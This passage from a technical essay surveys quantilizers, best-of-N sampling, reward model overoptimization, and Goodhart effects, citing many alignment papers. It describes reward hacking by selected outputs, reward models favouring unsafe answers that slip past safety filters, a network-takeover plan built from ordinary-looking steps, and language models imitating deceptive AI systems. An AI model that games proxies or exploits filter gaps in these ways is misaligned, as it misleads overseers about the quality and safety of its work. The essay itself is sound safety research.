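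The models were not maximizing their rewards in these failures, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimization. At step 99 of the worst run, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for being far above the target. In the last step of the harvesting run, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 460 points for imbalance, more than the roughly 254 points it earned from harvesting in the whole run. A competent maximizer would have stayed close to both targets and divided the harvest evenly.

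The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions. This fits the steady increases of five units well, though the experiments don't test it against alternatives such as a learned habit of treating more as better. In a separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that models that had gone wrong usually did not recover.

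The study gives no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so we can't use it to estimate how often current systems would fail. It does suggest that designers should enforce a threshold in code when they can, rather than rely on instructions alone. Here, a rule that blocked consumption whenever a level was above its target would have prevented the runaway cases. Short tests would also have missed some of the failures. A 40-step test would have found nothing unusual in the run that went wrong after step 41.

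## Quantilizers: sampling from the top of ordinary behaviour

A satisficer may take the first acceptable option it finds, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random. It starts from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers consider fairly safe, such as what people would do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so if q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

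Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this design in 2015. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system meant to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, and a flawed objective might give that plan a high score. People hardly ever act on such plans, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour is unlikely to choose one.

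### What happens as q shrinks

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible outputs. The third is a "hack", a rare output that scores well for a spurious reason.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

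A maximizer always chooses the hack. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the top half of the distribution, which consists of the hack's 2 percentage points and 48 of the good answer's 49. It therefore gives the hack 4% of the time and the good answer 96% of the time. The same calculation works for other values of q:

| q | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
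| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and at very small q it maximizes over the actions that distribution can produce. The best q is in between, as in the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues.

Designers who see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 0.5, because the score keeps rising even as acceptability falls by more than half. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, describes the risk level as a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, and the eventual failure may be sudden.

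### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Taylor's bound on harm takes four steps:

1. Actions below the top fraction have Q(a) = 0.
2. Actions within it keep their base probability, divided by q so that the total is 1. An action that straddles the cutoff gets less.
3. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action.
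4. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions, which is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a)c(a), the expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the chance is at most one in ten thousand. It gets that high only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. If they are spread evenly over all scores, it stays at one in a million.

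The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every possible c. They only need a base distribution with little expected harm, whereas in the graph games they had to know that the lab was dangerous and write a ban.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher average proxy score. Suppose a strategy guarantees, for every possible harm function, at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. It can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, because that action might be the only harmful one. Each action's probability is therefore at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these caps by filling the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

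Adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the objective doesn't give the same protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers methods that choose the one action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to demonstrations. If that action has a base probability of one in a billion, the method makes it a billion times as likely. With a continuous range of actions, the possible harm has no limit.

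### The same number for cost and risk

A quantilizer can be a very simple program. It draws actions from the base distribution until one scores above the cutoff, which it can estimate beforehand from a large sample. This takes 1/q draws on average, or 100 at q = 0.01. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, 299 give a 95% chance of including at least one action from the top 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. (Keeping the best of a fixed number of draws is a closely related method, but its probabilities are slightly different.)

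The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. A delivery driver with 20 stops can try 299 random orders and will probably find one in the best 1% of the 2.4 quintillion possible orders. That route may still be much longer than the shortest, because most random routes are poor. Sampling takes little computation because an action is good enough if it ranks high in the base distribution, even if it is far from the optimum.

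The number 1/q therefore determines both the average number of draws and the largest factor by which expected harm can increase. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a person has an independent 1/2 chance of doing each step well. The chance of doing all 20 well is 1 in 1,048,576, so a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to do the whole task well reliably. It then has to draw about a million plans for each one it carries out, and the bound on expected harm is about a million times the base level. If one in a million plans from the base distribution causes a disaster, the bound doesn't rule out a disaster every time the quantilizer acts.

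If people do each step of a 20-step task well 90% of the time, they complete the whole task about 12% of the time. A quantilizer then needs about eight draws to find a success, and it increases expected harm at most about eightfold. Quantilizing works best when actions drawn from the base distribution already succeed fairly often.

This comes closer to supporting the barrier argument than any earlier case. A company that can make an average of only 10,000 draws per decision can't set q below 1/10,000, so it can't increase expected harm more than 10,000-fold. But this protection exists because the agent searches blindly, not because the problem is hard.

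### Single steps and whole plans

If the agent can score each step separately, it can avoid the million draws by quantilizing each of the 20 steps with q = 1/2. This takes two draws per step on average, or 40 in total, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 26,000. The worst-case bound on harm stays the same. Each step can become twice as likely, so a particular sequence of 20 steps can still become about a million times as likely.

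Quantilizing each decision separately can increase expected harm more than quantilizing them together. For example, an agent might play two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes over pairs of numbers with q = 1/8, it picks a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes each game separately with the same q, both numbers are at least 0.875, and such pairs become 64 times as likely. If only these pairs are harmful, expected harm also increases 64-fold.

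Quantilizing each step separately is fine when the harm of a plan is the sum of the harms of its steps, because each step's expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. This limit may not hold for the whole plan when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Quantilizing makes no trade more than twice as likely, but it can make the sequence that spells out a dangerous program 2^1,000,000 times as likely. The example is contrived, but a plan to take control of a computer network could also consist of steps that look ordinary one by one.

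Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but leaves the agent little room to improve. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, each with a score that is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. If it picks from the top 1% of whole plans, its average score per decision rises only from 0.500 to about 0.524. If it picks from the top 1% at each decision, the average rises to 0.995, but a whole plan can become up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI accordingly lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

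Caps also multiply when an agent is trained in many rounds. To make improvement steady, *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the probability of every action between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its old value in each update, with higher ratios for better actions. If ε is 0.2 and each update starts from the previous policy, an action can become more than a million times as likely after 76 updates.

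### Quantilal policies

A Markov decision process has too many possible plans to rank them all, but an algorithm can use its structure. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) assumes that harm depends on which states the agent visits and adds up over time. A reference policy, such as a human operator's, serves as the base distribution.

The algorithm compares how much time the agent and the reference policy spend in each state, with later time counting for less. A policy is quantilal if it maximizes

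expected reward − η × the largest ratio between the agent's time in a state and the reference policy's time there.

The number η is an estimate of how much, on average, the proxy overrates the reference policy's behaviour. The formula gives the worst-case true reward, which occurs when the whole error is in the state whose share of time the agent has increased most.

Suppose a human operator spends 98% of the time in an office, where each step gives a reward of 0.5, and 2% in a server room, where each step gives 1. If η is 0.01 and all the error is in the server room, the proxy overrates each step there by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the extra reward. If η is above 0.01, the agent divides its time as the operator does, and if η is below 0.01, it spends as much time in the server room as it can.

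Kosoy finds an exact quantilal policy with a linear program. For each combination of state and action, the program has a variable for the share of time the agent spends in that state taking that action. It has one more variable for the guaranteed value. One set of constraints ensures that the agent can achieve these shares, and another bars it from states that the reference policy never visits. The running time is polynomial, and Kosoy concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimizing.

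It isn't easier either, so this result doesn't support the computational argument. The assumption that harm adds up over states also leaves out cases like the trading program, unless the states record the whole history of trades.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey worked out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than a maximizer or an imitator. In this analysis, an action's true value is its proxy score plus a part hidden from the agent. The designers' demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their hidden part averages at least −k, so the demonstrations mostly get right anything the designers left out of the objective.

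If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee, though the designers still have to choose q. Suppose k is 1:

| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 80 | −20 |

Here, q = 0.1 is better than both imitation and stronger selection. If the demonstrations all had similar proxy scores, imitation would be best, since selecting among them would add risk for almost no gain.

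Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose 90% of demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 5 and the rest have a hidden loss of 55. The average hidden effect is −1, so k is still 1. But if the harmful 10% also have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only those and gets a true value of 70 − 55 = 15. An imitator still gets 49. MIRI mentions the same weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

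If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, never from an intermediate q. For example, if losses are at most 20 and the top proxy score is 90, maximizing guarantees at least 70. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

A quantilizer suits a limited task where a modest improvement on human performance is enough and people's actions have few large hidden benefits. An agent that acts freely in the world probably doesn't meet these conditions, because its actions can have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad.

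### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
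| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q of the demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.01 to 0.5. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy. Carey trained each quantilizer five times.

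The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it.

This result is weaker than the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It also doesn't match the theory, because the guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden part is never positive. Carey notes that the theorems assume access to the base distribution, while the networks only approximated it from samples. A shortage of data may explain part of the result, since the top 1% is 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball.

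### Choosing q from data

The theorems don't specify how to set q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) leaves open the question of when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold as it learns.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set a similar cap from data. The method starts with a safe policy and an optimized but untested one. The user states an acceptable level of risk, such as 5% false claims in answers to medical questions. A program then looks for a cap on how much more likely any action may be under the untested policy than under the safe one.

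The program estimates the risk at a given cap from actions that the safe policy has already taken. If the new policy would take an action three times as often as the safe policy, the program counts the harm from that action three times. It starts with a low cap and raises it as long as the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's limit. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved performance because the agent wasted fewer tests on infeasible designs.

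This lets users state an acceptable level of risk, which they can do better than guess a value for q. But the program can only measure harms that someone has recorded. A thousand harmless observations can't show that a disaster has a probability below one in a million, so the method is better suited to frequent, moderate errors than to rare catastrophes.

### A few bits of choice

Choosing from the top fraction q provides about log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, which is 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at one in a million. One objection is that a quantilizer is therefore equivalent, up to a constant number of bits, to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. The argument has two halves:

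- An optimizer with n bits of output can pick one of about 2ⁿ strategies. If the base distribution gives each of these a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, the best one fills the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution by itself, unless there are even better strategies. A quantilizer with that q does at least as well.
- A fixed list of a few times 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution almost certainly contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ. An optimizer can find that draw and output its number on the list, which takes n bits plus a constant.

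AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's output and generally found it unsatisfactory. If quantilizing is equivalent to restricting output, it might seem to fail for the same reasons.

But the danger depends on what the bits specify. Twenty bits might encode a short computer program or specify one of a million plans that people would write. The first half of the argument assumes a base distribution that gives every short strategy a substantial probability. That assumption is reasonable for random programs but not for imitated human behaviour.

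Suppose people steer a robot with a joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 is like an optimizer with two bits of output that picks the best of four human attempts. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands instead, the robot twitches on the floor in nearly every sample, and q must be extremely small to produce any coffee. The base distribution also matters for power-seeking. The quantilizers in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem draw uniformly from all available outcomes, not from human behaviour.

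### Harm in the base distribution

Nobody can write down the distribution of safe human actions. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers the natural substitute, a language model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead describe the plans of someone who only thinks he is good, or even imitate a deceptive AI system pretending to be a good and very capable person.

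If a model sometimes imitates a deceptive system, a quantilizer makes those outputs more likely when they score highly. Suppose one output in 10,000 comes from such imitation and all of these outputs score at the very top. They make up 1% of the quantilizer's choices at q = 0.01 and all of them at q = 0.0001. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The computation it needs also grows in proportion to 1/q, while it gains only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so the same computation is probably better used to train a bigger model for longer.

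A commenter on the post argued that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, not safer than the model they sample from. Even this assumes that the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light selection. The commenter thought an unsafe base distribution was a bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety. This seems right, because the guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm.

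The same dependence weakens quantilization as an answer to Armstrong's argument that satisficers may build maximizers. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. If people do it once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in ten million. But many people now give tasks to AI agents every day. A base distribution based on their work would include delegation as an ordinary action, and some of those agents may optimize much harder than the quantilizer does.

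### When the top fraction is mostly bad

Quantilizing helps only if many of the actions in the top fraction are good. For some proxies, the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful. In that case, choosing randomly from the top is almost as bad as choosing the maximum. The theorem still limits harm to 1/q times the base level, but that may be far too much.

The theorems about Goodhart's law that Maier and colleagues draw on apply to quantilizers because they describe the average true value of the options in the proxy's top fraction. In the harmful regime, a smaller q takes more computation and gives a worse result.

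Designers could also exclude the very top. In the example with three outputs, skipping the top 2% and choosing from the next 48% gives the good answer every time. Taylor's quantilizer doesn't do this because its guarantee has to cover every pattern of harm, including one where the harmful actions are just below the excluded part. Skipping the top 2% and choosing from the next 8% makes each remaining action 12.5 times as likely, while choosing from the whole top 10% makes each action ten times as likely. Excluding the top therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it may be worthwhile if the designers have good reason to believe that the proxy's worst errors are at the extreme.

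### Reaching the top without sampling

A sampling quantilizer needs more computation to take more risk. Methods that find high-scoring actions more directly don't have this limit. For example, if the training data include scores, developers can train a model to produce outputs for a requested score, then request one in the top 5%. This takes one draw, while sampling would take 20. If they request a score that rarely occurs in the data, the model has to extrapolate, and nothing keeps the probability of its outputs under the cap.

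Another commenter on Jermyn's post proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for good work gradually rises. Suppose developers train a new model on 10,000 outputs from the top 1% of an old one, and do this three times, starting each round from the latest model. Collecting the training data takes 3 million draws in total. If the training works perfectly, the final model produces outputs from the top millionth of the original distribution in one draw each. Sampling such outputs directly from the original model would take about a million draws each, so training takes fewer draws overall if the developers need more than three outputs. Both methods allow up to a million-fold increase in harm.

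The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn replied that gradual improvement might keep the model from suddenly switching to imitating a deceptive AI system, but didn't find this very reassuring, since a continuous path might lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

Kosoy's linear program also breaks the link between computation and risk. A lower η lets the agent depart further from the reference policy, but the program has the same number of variables and constraints. Anyone who uses methods like these has to choose and enforce a limit on that departure, because the computation required no longer limits it.

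## Best-of-N sampling from language models

Developers already use best-of-N sampling, a method similar to quantilization. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use the method to get better answers from a finished model and to select good answers for training a new one.

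### The same cap as a quantilizer

Best-of-N can return an answer only if that answer is among the N draws. If the base model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is at most Np. So best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, the same limit that applies to a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given answer. If no two answers have the same score, it is Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the earlier model with three outputs, the hack has a base probability of 2% and the highest score, so F = 1 and G = 0.98. Best-of-10 therefore returns the hack 18% of the time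 and best-of-50 returns it 64% of the time. Quantilizers with q = 1/10 and q = 1/50 return it 20% and 100% of the time.

Best-of-N is a little milder because it sometimes draws nothing from the top 1/N of answers. For large N this happens about 37% of the time, and the user then gets a lower-ranked answer.

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the base model. To calculate this, take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probability, and average it over answers from the new distribution. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

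log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000, so drawing a hundred times as many samples adds only 4.5 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that the N draws will almost certainly all differ.

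### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens as N grows. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, and then selected answers by proxy score. As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

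The change in gold score closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the peak is at N = 100, then under this formula the score returns to the base model's level at about 5 million draws, so too much selection does its damage slowly in this setting. Gao and colleagues found the formula using N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

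Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the data matter. In their model, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No selection method can then improve average quality by more than

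σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The developers can therefore run out of either selection or information. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the limit. More data helps very slowly, since going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

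In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true score over all N up to 8,192 grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

### Where to stop

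Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem about the shape of these curves. As N grows, average true quality can follow one of four courses:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises, then falls. They call this reward hacking.
- It falls, then rises. They call this reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

In the second case, the hacking threshold is the value of N at which average true quality peaks. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5% are hacks whose true quality is 0. Average true quality is then 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 when N = 4, and falls to 0.52 at N = 10 and 0.01 at N = 100, so the hacking threshold is 4.

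The theorem is false for some bounded measures of true quality, although it is stated for all of them. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if its proxy score ranks between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%. The chance of an acceptable answer is 31% at N = 1, 35% at N = 2, 12% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 100, so it has both a peak and a trough as N grows. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if true quality has at most one peak or trough when answers are ranked by proxy score, as in the example with the hacks.

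Khalaf and colleagues also provide a method for finding the threshold, called HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of answers from the base model, with both a proxy score and a true score for each. The true scores might come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1.
3. Weight each answer by N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is how much more or less likely best-of-N makes an answer of that rank. The weighted average estimates true quality at any N without new draws.
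4. Solve for the N at which this average stops rising.

They tested this method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and small proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences. When true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, the method could stop at the peak. Some proxies were so poor that any selection lowered true quality, so the best choice was to draw a single answer. Developers need true quality scores for a sample of answers to calibrate the method, and the calibration won't account for hacks too rare to appear in that sample.

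### Coverage and the cost of sampling

Drawing more samples helps only if the base model sometimes produces good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, C, which compares the base model with a better target policy. For each answer, they divide its probability under the target by its probability under the base model, and C is the average of this ratio over the target's answers. If the base model solves a maths problem 1% of the time, and the target always solves it with the same correct solutions in the same relative proportions, C is 100.

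Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the base model's answers, with all scores between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target's average true score by at most

C/N + √(Nε²).

The first term covers the risk that the draws contain no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term follows from the cap. Since no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.01, this term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the full range of the scale, at N = 10,000.

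Suppose C is small and ε is 0.001. Still ignoring constants and logarithms, the best N is about 100, which guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of N does better. They also prove that another method can reduce the shortfall to about 0.001 with about 1,000 draws, and that no method that only samples and scores answers can do so with far fewer.

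Their own method uses a parameter, β, to limit how strongly it favours the highest scores, however many answers are drawn. It calculates a cutoff from the sampled scores and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Extra draws only bring the result closer to a fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

They tested both methods with up to 8,192 draws per question. On grade-school maths problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini, using a better reward model made more difference than using a better selection method. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%.

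Theory offers a reason why best-of-N did so well here. The method comes close to the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and no answer's probability under the target is much more than C times its base probability. The second condition holds when every answer is either right or wrong, as in these tests.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to correct the scores before choosing the highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score. The resulting pessimistic score is high only if the answer looks both good and familiar.

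They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 draws. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
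| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, which is stronger evidence that the reward model failed badly there than that familiarity is valuable. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that wasn't in the required format, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

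Like Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic agent, this method can't tell useful novelty from harmful novelty.

### When answers must also pass a safety filter

Developers can add a safety model that rejects harmful answers before the reward model ranks the rest. The safety model will miss some harmful answers, and the reward model can then favour those. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call this safety hacking in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*.

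In their toy example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter rejects the remaining 60%. The unsafe answers that pass are worse on average, but the reward model makes much larger errors on them, so the highest scores tend to go to unsafe answers. The unsafe share of returned answers rises from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, even though the filter's accuracy doesn't change.

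The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful prompts from standard safety tests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier checked whether the chosen answer was harmful. The share of chosen answers classified as harmful rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256.

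With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the harmful share fell to 6.8%. With either reward model, 1.6% of the chosen answers were harmful because no safe answer had passed the filter. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a harmful answer outscored every safe one. To judge how safe the whole system is, developers therefore need to know both the filter's error rate and how the reward model ranks the filter's mistakes.

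A pessimistic method like Huang and colleagues' limits how much selection amplifies these mistakes, but it can't remove harmful answers that have already passed. With Skywork, it chose a harmful answer 8.7% of the time, more often than plain selection did. Pessimism reduces the harm from a reward model that favours harmful answers, but it also reduces the benefit of one that favours safe answers.

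### Heavy-tailed errors

When developers train a model on a reward instead of using best-of-N sampling, they often limit the model's KL divergence from the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a limit can fail if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

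Suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.01 × log(10,000), or 0.09 (0.08 if calculated more exactly). Giving answers that score above a million just once in 100,000 times produces the same gain with a divergence below 0.0002. A policy can therefore raise the average proxy score by any amount with almost no divergence from the base model.

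True quality hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the base model. If the tail were exponential, with the chance of exceeding t equal to e⁻ᵗ, the same trick at t = 1,000 would require about 10 nats.

KL divergence allows this because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability. In the example, a policy with a divergence of 0.08 makes some answers 10,000 times as likely. Best-of-10 has a much larger divergence, 1.40, but makes no answer more than ten times as likely. Of the two limits, only the N-fold cap limits the damage if the rare answers are disastrous.

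Heavy-tailed errors can make selection useless even with a cap, which agrees with the theorems about Goodhart's law that Maier and colleagues draw on. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a satisficer that picks at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, the average true quality of the picks falls back to the base level as the threshold rises. If the independent errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true quality has no upper limit, the average instead rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true quality.

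They tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but rewards from other sources, such as money earned, may well have heavier tails.

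### A fixed threshold or the best of N

A developer could also set a threshold and return the first answer that passes, as a satisficer would. As with the sampling quantilizer, this takes 1/q draws on average if a fraction q of answers pass. In the example where quality equals rank and the top 5% are hacks, the two rules compare as follows:

| Average draws | Quality with best-of-N | Quality with a threshold |
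|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |

With two or four draws, the threshold gives better answers than best-of-N for the same amount of computation, which supports the argument that satisficers need less computation. At 20 draws, only the top 5% of answers pass the threshold, and all of them are hacks. Best-of-20 still returns a good answer whenever it draws no hacks, so a strict satisficer does worse than an agent that takes the highest score it can find.

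The table assumes that the developer knows which threshold score marks the top half or top quarter of answers to each prompt. Estimating that score requires a sample of answers. If the developer instead used a single threshold for all prompts, half the answers to an easy question might pass, but only one in a million answers to a hard one. On the hard question, the satisficer would need a million draws on average and could make a harmful answer a million times as likely.

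Best-of-N has the same cap on every prompt, but it uses all N draws even if the first answer was fine, and the developer still has to choose N. A system can combine the two rules by returning the first answer that passes and handing the question to a person if none of N draws does. It usually stops early, and no answer becomes more than N times as likely, because any answer it returns is one of at most N draws.

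### From sampling to training

Most of these experiments measure answer quality, either by correct solutions to maths problems or by the score from a larger reward model, which is itself a proxy. A fall in accuracy from 79% to 71% is not catastrophic. The study of safety filters comes closest to measuring serious harm, but it counts texts that another classifier judges harmful and does not measure their consequences.

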